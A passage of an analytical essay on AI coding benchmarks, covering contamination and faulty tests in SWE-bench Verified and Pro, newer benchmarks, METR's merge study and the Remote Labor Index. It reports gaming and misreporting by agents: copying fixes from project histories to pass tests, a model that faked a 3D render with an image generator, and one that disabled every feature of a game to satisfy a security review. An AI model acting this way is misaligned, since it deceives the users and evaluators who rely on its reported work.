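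The short sessions could have hidden some improvements from checklist feedback. Up to 8 points on the checklist are for things such as a working victory condition and a clean restart, which many players would never have reached. That might explain why RA did not rise, but it can't easily explain a fall, since a better ending doesn't make the first minute worse.

Ratings were only weakly correlated (0.16) with how long people played. This doesn't show whether longer sessions would have changed the ratings, since people may have played longer because they liked the game or found it confusing. The team could test this by randomly assigning some raters to play for one minute and others for 20. If both groups ranked the games in the same order, 73 seconds would be long enough to rank them.

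Data from ordinary players are consistent with one of AAAWorld's comparisons. *Playgama launches AI Game Index to rank coding agents* (Feld, 2026) reports figures from the games company Playgama on 4,200 games that people made with AI and published in September and October 2026. Games made with OpenAI's Astra received a median of 65 likes per 1,000 plays, compared with 39 for Claude Opus. The median play lasted three and a half to five minutes, depending on the model, but Playgama ignores sessions under 30 seconds. Developers also chose their own models and games, so Astra's users may have been more experienced or preferred popular types of game. This makes the index weaker evidence about the models than AAAWorld's comparison on identical tasks.

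### A reviewer trained on players' ratings

Human ratings are slow to collect, so Zhou and colleagues trained models to predict them. They used 1,213 rated games from 255 tasks and kept the games from 25 of those tasks for a final test. One model, with 35 billion parameters, scores a game from 16 frames of a recording of a person playing it. A smaller model plays the game itself and scores what appears on screen.

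On the final test, the larger reviewer's scores differed from the players' by 7.45 points on average, compared with 24.82 on the same recordings for GPT-6 Astra, which did not have this training. But the two ranked the games almost equally well, with correlations of 0.383 and 0.381 with the players' scores, so the main effect of the training was to make the reviewer's scores low like the players'.

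An average error of 7.45 points may not be much better than guessing. In the revision experiment, the ratings of the first versions had a standard deviation of roughly 9 to 11 points across tasks. If ratings follow a normal distribution, someone who guessed the average score for every game would be off by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, or 7 to 8.5 points. The test games came from more models and probably varied more, so the reviewer's advantage over guessing should be somewhat larger than this suggests.

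The smaller reviewer is more practical because it needs no human player. Its average error was 7.85 points. When players clearly preferred one of two games for the same task, it picked that game 69.75% of the time, up from 61.42% before training.

Neither result shows what would happen if an agent tried to raise the reviewer's scores. The games in the final test came from agents that had never seen those scores. An agent that could check its score 50 times might discover that a bright impact flash or a large score display adds 5 points, and put one in every game. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that tests, scoring lists and trained judges only approximate what a user wants, and that they become less accurate approximations when developers train models against them. The AAAWorld team could test its reviewer by repeating the revision experiment with the reviewer's scores as the feedback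 and new players as the final judges, but it has not published such a test.

### The closed set

Another risk is that a developer trains a model on the 135 public tasks. The closed set should expose this, as other held-out sets do, because that model would do much better on the open set than on the closed set, while other models wouldn't. Rotation limits how often a company receives the same hidden prompt when testers run its model. Gemini 3.7 Flash has already received all 1,001 prompts, because it built the early versions used to set the difficulty labels.

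Zhou and colleagues haven't reported any results from the closed set, so it is unclear how well it would reveal that a model had been tuned to the public tasks. They could test this by fine-tuning an open model on the 135 public tasks and asking players to rate its games on both sets before and after the training. If ratings rose only on the public tasks, that would show that the closed set can reveal this kind of tuning.

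The closed set would be less effective against a developer that trained on the whole category. The prompt template is public, and anyone can fill it in with the names of a few thousand Steam games. A model trained on those prompts would do better on both sets, so the closed set, like Castillo's pelican test, would miss this kind of training. Hidden tasks also can't prevent what happened in the revision experiment, because the agent needed only the scoring rules while it worked, and the 41 checks are public.

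## SWE-bench Verified and the tests that followed it

Repository tasks are much closer to a software developer's work than making new games is, and automatic tests can score them without anyone judging by eye. But model developers can optimise for them too. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repository tasks, was a standard benchmark in announcements of new coding models for about 18 months. OpenAI, which had created the set, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and several newer tests try to avoid the set's problems.

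### From a bug report to a test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on the history of 12 open-source Python projects on the website GitHub. When users find a bug in one of these projects, they describe it in a post called an issue. A programmer then proposes a fix, usually with new tests. Once the project accepts the fix, anyone can look up both the earlier code and the fix.

One task comes from Django, a library for building websites. Its login code searched the database for a user even when nobody had entered a username. The accepted fix adds two lines that skip the search if the username or password is missing. In SWE-bench, the agent receives the issue and the old code, but not the fix or the tests. When the agent finishes, the testing software runs two groups of tests on its code: tests that failed on the old code, and tests that already passed, which check that the fix hasn't broken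 anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

Many of the 2,294 original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaned-up subset of 500 tasks. To select them, OpenAI hired 93 developers and had three of them review each of 1,699 tasks.

Most of these tasks are small. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, counted 161 that require changing only one or two lines. *RepoMirage* (2026) cites earlier work showing that more than 80% require changes to a single file, and found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved. Adding shared worlds to the mining game would involve dozens of passages of code, so even a perfect score on Verified would be limited evidence that a model could make such a change.

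### What models remember

The 12 projects and their fixes are public, so models have probably seen many of them in training. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) looked for signs of this by asking ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic which file had to change to fix an issue. The models received only the issue's text and the project's name. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, which did best on Verified.

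| Source of the issues | Issues | Correct file, all issues | Correct file, issues that mention no path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 47% |

The 76% isn't suspicious by itself, because someone who works on Django every day could often name the right file too. Newer issues are a better comparison, since general knowledge of a project should help with both old and new ones. The 17-point gap is too large to be chance. But reviewers had chosen the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which would make the file easier to guess, and projects move and rename files after a model's training ends. The 7-point gap between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench could come from clearer descriptions or from chance.

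In another experiment, the researchers deleted the functions that the accepted fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of the model's five-token sequences that also appeared in the accepted solution. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. Clear issue descriptions can't easily explain this gap, because an issue rarely determines the exact wording of the code. But most of a function usually predates the fix, so the model may have remembered the project's old code without having seen the fix.

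The strongest evidence comes from a test that gave models only the lines before the changed code, with no description of the bug, and asked them to continue. They reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of the Verified tasks. Some of these passages may be short and easy to predict, but that is unlikely to explain matches in nearly a third of the tasks.

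### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the score

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It chose 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

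They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task, for example, asks the agent to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. The accepted fix for one task dealt with three bugs in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one.

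About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. An agent without inside knowledge that solved all the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% had very little room left to improve. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

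To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers, so a judge model checked that its prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced fixes or details of the descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line Django login fix when given the task's ID and part of a sentence.

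OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model remembered. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts look for remembered tasks too, by revealing each issue piece by piece to models that had no access to the code. For every model, they found clear signs of memory in more than 65% of the tasks, and recall of parts of the fix or the tests in more than 18%. Neither investigation shows how much remembering raised the models' scores, since they might have solved many of those tasks anyway.

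An agent can also find the answer while it works. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes agents that copied the accepted fix from the project's later history, and issues that state the fix. Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to reveal this because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) had already identified a flaw in the validation process that weakened the tests. The research group Epoch AI once described the error rate in Verified as relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

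### Tasks newer than the model

Some tests use new tasks, because a model can't have memorized a task that didn't exist when its training ended. An early test of this kind in mathematics was GSM1k (2024), which has newly written school problems that resemble those in GSM8K, the older set that Bean and colleagues use as an example of contamination. LiveCodeBench, also from 2024, keeps adding new problems from programming contests.

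*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to repository tasks. Its software started with about 450,000 proposed changes on GitHub and kept those that resolved an issue, included tests and met several other conditions. A language model read each project's documentation and wrote installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. The software then confirmed that the tests failed before the fix and passed after it. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, and 294 of the tasks went into a benchmark. Each model attempts the benchmark five times in the same simple harness, and the leaderboard marks results that include tasks older than the model.

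The next table compares seven open models on Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025. The last column gives each model's score on the 2025 tasks as a percentage of its Verified score.

| Model | Verified | Fresh tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 62% |
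| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 65% |

All seven models did worse on the fresh tasks. That alone isn't evidence of contamination, because no person had reviewed those tasks and more of them may be vague or impossible. Comparing the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 is more useful. The March version scored 4.5 points higher on Verified but 0.6 points lower on the fresh tasks, so its drop between the two sets was 5.1 points larger. Differences between runs would give that figure a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. The result suggests that much of the March version's improvement on Verified didn't carry over to new work, whether because it had memorized the tasks or because DeepSeek had trained it on similar ones.

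Drops in points can also mislead when models start from very different scores. Qwen2.5-72B lost only 2 points, but it started at just 11.3, so the table gives the share of its score that each model kept. Llama 4 Maverick kept 76%, more than either DeepSeek version. These results therefore show no sign that Meta had tuned the public version for Verified in particular.

Tasks do not stay fresh for long. Those from spring 2025 are older than every leading model of late 2026, and Badertdinov and colleagues released their large collection partly as training data. Testers must therefore keep replacing the tasks, which makes scores from different months hard to compare. The March 2026 set had only 110 tasks, so a score near 50% had a margin of error of about 9 points.

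Automatic collection also lets bad tasks through. The team trained a model to predict whether a task's tests were fair, and its predictions matched human reviewers' judgments 67% of the time. Always choosing the more common answer would have matched them 56% of the time.

### Rewritten versions of known tasks

Chen and colleagues disguised existing tasks instead of finding new ones. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered functions within files, and rewrote code near the bug without fixing it. They renamed things consistently, so if "QuerySet" became "LedgerSuite", "Query" became "Ledger" in other names too. Software changed the names in the agent's commands back to the originals, so the project still ran normally.

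| Model | Original tasks | Renamed only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell further, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. Of the four changes, renaming had the largest effect, and rewording the issue alone had little or no effect.

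The models may have relied on names they remembered, but names also carry information that any programmer would use. "QuerySet" suggests a set of database queries, while "LedgerSuite" suggests accounting. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports a similar effect. When researchers disguised file paths, Qwen2.5-14B's success at finding the faulty file fell from 62.3% to 42.0%. Neither drop by itself shows how much the models had relied on memory and how much on the information in the names or paths.

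As a check, Chen and colleagues made all four changes to 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both before and after. If the changes had hurt it as much as on Verified, it would have solved about 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference of four or five tasks. The number of actions the agent took is better evidence. The changes increased it by only 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on Verified. This suggests that the agent had been using its familiarity with the older projects to navigate them.

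Rewriting the tasks to disguise them takes fairly little effort and can produce a different version for every run. But the disguised tasks keep the faults of the old tests, and a developer could train a model on renamed copies of the same projects.

### Private code and how to read a drop

The data company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to have larger tasks that would be harder to train on. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects, and the accepted solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The public set has 731 tasks. Scale AI keeps another 858 from different open-source projects as a held-out set, and 276 more come from 18 private codebases obtained from start-ups. The open-source projects have copyleft licences, which require people who distribute a modified version to share its source code. Deng and colleagues hoped that this legal risk would keep the code out of commercial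 training data, although companies could still use it.

The prompts also include written requirements and the names that the tests expect. Without this help, GPT-5's score on the public set fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Part of the drop came from correct solutions that the tests wrongly rejected, but the drop also shows how much of the specification people had already worked out for the agent.

Deng and colleagues published results for the public and commercial sets in September 2025.

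| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 | 61% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 | 73% |

The public scores here come from runs with a cost limit of $2 per task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on the public tasks in these runs but 42.7% on the same tasks in the paper's main results, so run settings can change a score substantially. Comparing the 42.7% with its 9.1% on the commercial set would suggest that its ability collapsed on private code, but the cost limit for the commercial runs isn't stated.

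Even with identical settings, a drop could have several causes. The start-ups' code might be harder to understand or have worse documentation, which would lower every model's score without any contamination. If one model drops much more than others of similar strength, its developer may have tuned it for the public tasks. GPT-5 with high reasoning was 3.2 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 on the public set and 2.1 points behind on the commercial set, so it dropped 5.3 points more. But the commercial set has so few tasks that the margin of error on that figure is roughly 7 or 8 points, so the result is compatible with no special tuning.

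Like the pelican grid, this comparison can't detect training that all the developers did to the same extent. The held-out set would be a better check, because its tasks come from the same kind of projects as the public ones and should be about equally difficult. A model that scored 50% on one set should score between about 45% and 55% on the other. Deng and colleagues reserved the held-out set for future checks and published no scores from it.

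Private test sets have their own weaknesses. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, so they have to take the owner's word that the tests are fair. Repeated testing also leaks information, even if nobody outside sees a task. If a developer tries ten equally good versions of a model on the 276 commercial tasks, and each version has a 50% chance of solving any task, the best score will on average be about 4.6 points above the true 50%. The best of Meta's private variants could be overrated in Chatbot Arena for the same reason. And if the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the text of every task.

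### SWE-bench Pro loses its endorsement

When OpenAI abandoned Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. It had found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from Pro. A post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objected to the recommendation, based on a review of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task was to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address.

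OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken.

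The top score was 80.3%, but if all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. The best model must therefore have passed at least a third of them. Lenient tests would explain some of those passes. For others, the model may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the fix or found it in the project's history.

The true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it could miss lenient tests, which tend to produce passes. The engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could not have found lenient tests in the others.

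By late 2026, SWE-bench Pro had lost much of its standing, though some developers still used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a new model, still includes a Pro score, but its developers changed the test environment so that agents couldn't read the answers in it. That precaution makes the score more credible, but the score still depends on the same faulty tests.

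### Newly written tasks

Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, a 2026 benchmark, contains 113 new tasks that programmers wrote for existing open-source projects. The projects never adopted the solutions, so an agent can't find them in a project's history. According to Epoch AI, the tasks cover 91 projects in five programming languages, and agents work without internet access. Each task has hand-written tests that check what the program does, so they should accept any correct solution, whatever names it uses in its code.

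The tasks' reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro, by Datacurve's count. The company also reports that Pro's tests wrongly passed solutions at a rate of 8% and wrongly failed them at a rate of 25%. If those are the shares of incorrect and correct solutions that the tests misjudge, a model that really solves 80% of Pro's tasks would score about 62% and one that solves 60% would score about 48%, which shrinks a 20-point difference to 13. A perfect model would score 75%, less than the actual record of 80.3%, so either the error rates must have been lower for the best models' solutions or those models had learned what the tests expected.

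Datacurve sells training data for coding models, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. A model trained on that data might do well on *DeepSWE* because the same company designed both, and this effect would be hard to detect without tests from someone else.

*DeepSWE* has nevertheless taken over part of SWE-bench Pro's role. It replaced a set of Pro tasks in Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, according to an account of a conference talk about the benchmark (AI Engineer, 2026). Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page, which collects 36,289 results from 68 model configurations, lists the benchmark as not saturated, so it can still distinguish between the best models.

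Developers may soon train models on DeepSWE, deliberately or by accident, because its tasks, tests and reference solutions are all public. *Auditing DeepSWE*, a review by one person, also found that four reference solutions failed their own tests, but couldn't establish why. That is a much smaller known problem than SWE-bench Pro's, but the review didn't examine every task as thoroughly as OpenAI's engineers had examined the tasks they received. It confirmed the originality of only one task.

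Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes an even more demanding test from September 2026, with 34 tasks and up to 20 hours for each. Such long tasks are expensive to write and run, and with so few of them, solving one more raises the score by about 3 points. One task is to rebuild git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in the programming language Zig. This is serious engineering, but git is even better documented than Minecraft, and the agent has a complete working original to imitate.

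## Merged code and paid projects: two tests of practical use

Code that passes a benchmark's tests may still never be used. On a real project, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the code) reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official version. A freelancer's client similarly decides whether to accept the work. These decisions are a closer measure of automation ability than test scores are, because if nobody accepts an agent's work, a person still has to finish the job.

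### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures the gap between passing tests and getting code accepted. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI agents can do, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, written by AI agents for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents used five models, all from 2025 or earlier, ranging from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

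Maintainers don't always agree about what makes a good fix. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. They accepted 68% of the human fixes and, based on the published averages, a little under 40% of the AI fixes that had passed the tests.

METR treats 68% as a perfect score and divides by it, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On that scale, roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The exact share is uncertain because the 68% is based on 47 human fixes and has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars leave out. About 70% of the passing AI fixes would count as good enough if the true figure were 55%, and slightly less than half would if it were 81%. Even at 70%,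 the tests passed many fixes that maintainers would send back.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some fixes didn't solve the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more fixes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected fixes failed only on code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

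If a fix doesn't solve the problem, the agent has failed, and the tests were too lenient to detect it. Rejections for style are weaker evidence about ability because each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor who ignores a naming convention can correct the code after the maintainer comments on it. METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable code, and thinks better prompts could solve many of the quality problems.

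Some of the rejected fixes were nearly finished. The share of the agents' fixes that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers would merge. When METR also counted as mergeable every fix that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable, the gap fell to 23.8 points.

In other ways, the study favored the agents. METR deleted debugging files the agents had left behind and told the maintainers not to ask for new tests, which real projects often require. The tasks were also small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average.

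METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests but only about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. This gap is much larger than the gap in acceptance rates because success falls only slowly as these tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in success greatly shortens the time horizon. Both figures are imprecise because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

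It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is closing or widening. Across all five models, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the finding that half of the passing fixes fell short may not apply to them.

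A more practical measure would be how much human time an agent saves. Suppose a person needs an hour to write a fix. If an agent's version needs ten minutes of review and five more after a correction, it saves 45 minutes. If someone has to spend an hour fixing the agent's version, it saves nothing. Both versions would count as rejections in METR's study.

### Do developers finish sooner?

METR had already measured how AI tools affected the time developers took, in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The best models of the time could complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without help.

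The developers misjudged how AI affected their own daily work, which they knew far better than someone watching a video knows a game's code. This is a good reason to distrust impressions of productivity, even from people who use the tools.

In February 2026, METR published results from a follow-up with newer tools, which no longer found a slowdown. Returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although neither difference was statistically significant. The real benefit was probably larger, because many developers kept tasks they didn't want to do without AI out of the study, so it missed some of the work where AI helped most.

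### The Remote Labor Index

Most paid computer work isn't a change to an open-source project. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether agents can complete whole commissions. It uses 240 projects collected from freelancers and other professionals, covering 23 categories of work, including video, architecture, product design, audio and game development. The projects took the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and typically cost a few hundred dollars. Only ten are public.

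An agent receives the client's brief and any files that came with it, and must produce the finished work without asking questions. Three evaluators compare the result with what the professional delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects where a majority of evaluators consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

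The team first tried detailed scoring lists, but found that an agent could satisfy the items and still deliver unprofessional work. AAAWorld's checklist had the same problem with games.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The team's audits are better evidence that the evaluators' judgments were reliable. The team checked every project that the evaluators had accepted, and two of the researchers reviewed 50 random comparisons and found no acceptable project that the evaluators had rejected.

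| Agent or model | Scores published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First half of 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

The best agent in 2025 completed only about six of the 240 projects, so the differences between the early scores could easily be due to chance. Fable 5 completed about 38, with a margin of error of 4 to 5 percentage points, so agents have clearly improved. The first figure published for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects.

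Part of the increase came from a new set-up rather than better models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July agents had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. In 2025, agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and some had a time limit of one hour. Running GPT-5 with the July tools and budget would show how much of the increase came from the new set-up.

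### A demo and a commission

Several projects in the index closely resemble the demos people post. In one, a client wants a browser game called Mega Merge, in which players drop objects into a box and combine matching ones. It should resemble the popular *Watermelon Game* but have its own mechanics. It must work with both touch and mouse, show the next object, play relaxing music and fit into 5 megabytes. Another client wants a game with planets and weapons, made in the Unity game engine, and asks for commented code and instructions as well as a working build.

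The Mega Merge brief relies partly on a familiar name to describe the game, as a demo prompt does with "Minecraft". But evaluators compare the agent's game with a professional's, while people who watch a demo tend to compare it with what they expected from an AI. In 2025, evaluators rejected some working web games because the graphics weren't good enough. The index publishes only overall automation rates, so it is unclear how often the newer models succeed at games.

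In the 3D projects, the client often wants one particular object. A demo prompt might ask for a beautiful gold ring, and any attractive ring would do. A client in the index already had an engagement ring and wanted to see it with a differently cut stone. The agent had to rebuild the ring from a photograph and a table of specifications, then deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety still considered it unprofessional because the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crude.

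One client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic views of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive view, but it made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. The picture would have looked like a success in a social media post, but the client would have discovered the problem on opening the model.

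These failures come from a lack of ability, or in the bathroom case a lack of honesty, and not from the test itself. The same is true of many failures in 2025, when evaluators found incomplete work in 35.7% of projects and damaged or empty files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, an error it should have caught without a client's feedback.

Other rejections may be due to the test's format. Clients normally see a draft and ask for changes, but the agents in the index couldn't ask a client questions or receive comments. The critic agent provided some of this feedback to the July models, but it had to infer the client's taste from the brief.

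Feedback from a client can make a big difference. *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (Toumbourou, 2026) describes a fighting game commissioned by a child who had drawn its five heroes and twelve villains. The first version, built in June mostly with Claude Code, was dull after a couple of minutes, and the boy explained what was missing. By November, Fable 5.2 had produced a game from his drawings that Toumbourou found a lot of fun. This is one uncle's opinion of an unpaid project, but the game had to match someone else's design. The result also suggests that the July scores are already out of date for games.

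### What the automation rate leaves out

The 15.8% automation rate applies to the projects tested, not to remote work as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues left out ordinary writing jobs, partly because AI could already do many of them, which makes the rate lower than it would be for the whole market. They also left out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, which probably makes the rate higher.

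A low rate is also not evidence that agents are bad at programming. Most of the projects involve sound, images, video or 3D design, and the index excludes back-end development, which means writing the code that runs behind a website. Even in 2025, agents could produce interactive charts for the web that clients would accept.

Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on the index wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession, because the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. Someone has already found the client, settled what the client wants and collected the files, which can be a large part of a freelancer's work.

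The index also doesn't support predicting an agent's success from the length of a job. Longer coding tasks are usually harder for agents, but in the index the success rate was flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they struggled to playtest a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. An agent that codes for five hours without help therefore can't necessarily do five hours of other work.

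Human evaluation is slow, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge. It adjusted the judge's threshold until the overall acceptance rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. At that threshold, the judge accepted 17.9% of projects by the newer GPT-5.5 and 18.8% of those by the newer Opus 4.8, more than twice the rates from human evaluators. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. It had trouble operating the professional software needed to inspect the files, so it could miss faults such as the fake bathroom picture.

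Partial scores can exaggerate readiness too. Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average in October 2026. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

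### Spawn, a game that agents maintain

The best counterevidence also comes from a game. Spawn is a multiplayer online world where players can change their surroundings by asking an AI character called Savi. Willison (2026) tried it on his phone in October, asked for a dragon and a castle, and was soon riding the dragon around the castle. He also summarised an account by Spawn's developer, Jacob Sansbury, of how AI agents develop the game largely by themselves.

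The agents change the live program directly and release new versions every hour. About 60% of their work starts with an error, a bug report, something odd in the logs or a feature request. When a player runs into a bug, Savi reports it to another agent, which classifies it as a real fault, something to leave alone or a design question. For real faults, the player usually gets a fix within an hour and a message about it in the same chat.

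This is much closer to a software developer's job than building a new game, because the agents maintain a program people use. If Sansbury's account is accurate, agents can already do a lot of maintenance without a person directing each change.

However, this is the company's own account of its success, and Willison tested the game for only a few minutes. Spawn also spends over $3 million a month on tokens, about 30 times its payroll. The same money would pay 200 engineers $15,000 a month each. The agents may get more done than 200 engineers would, but no published comparison shows whether they do.

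The choice of model also matters a lot. Sansbury credits Fable 5 and then Fable 5.1 with making this way of working possible, and found that Opus 5.5 wasn't good enough. Sansbury says that when the company asked GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review, the agent disabled every feature and marked it to be turned on again after the security work.

The change might have passed a test that checked only for security holes, because a program with no working features has few of them. Nobody stated that the game had to remain playable, but any programmer would have assumed it, so I would count this as a failure of ability even though the instructions may have been incomplete. Players in both *3D GameDev Arena* and AAAWorld had liked Astra's games. One incident can't establish how good Astra is at maintenance, but it shows that a model can be good at making new games and still damage an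 existing one.

Spawn can tolerate such mistakes because it can reverse a broken change in 30 seconds. The company breaks things on purpose to check that recovery works. A dragon that disappears for a minute only annoys a player, but reversing a change to hospital software doesn't help a patient who has already received the wrong dose. Willison has trouble imagining this style of development where errors have higher stakes.

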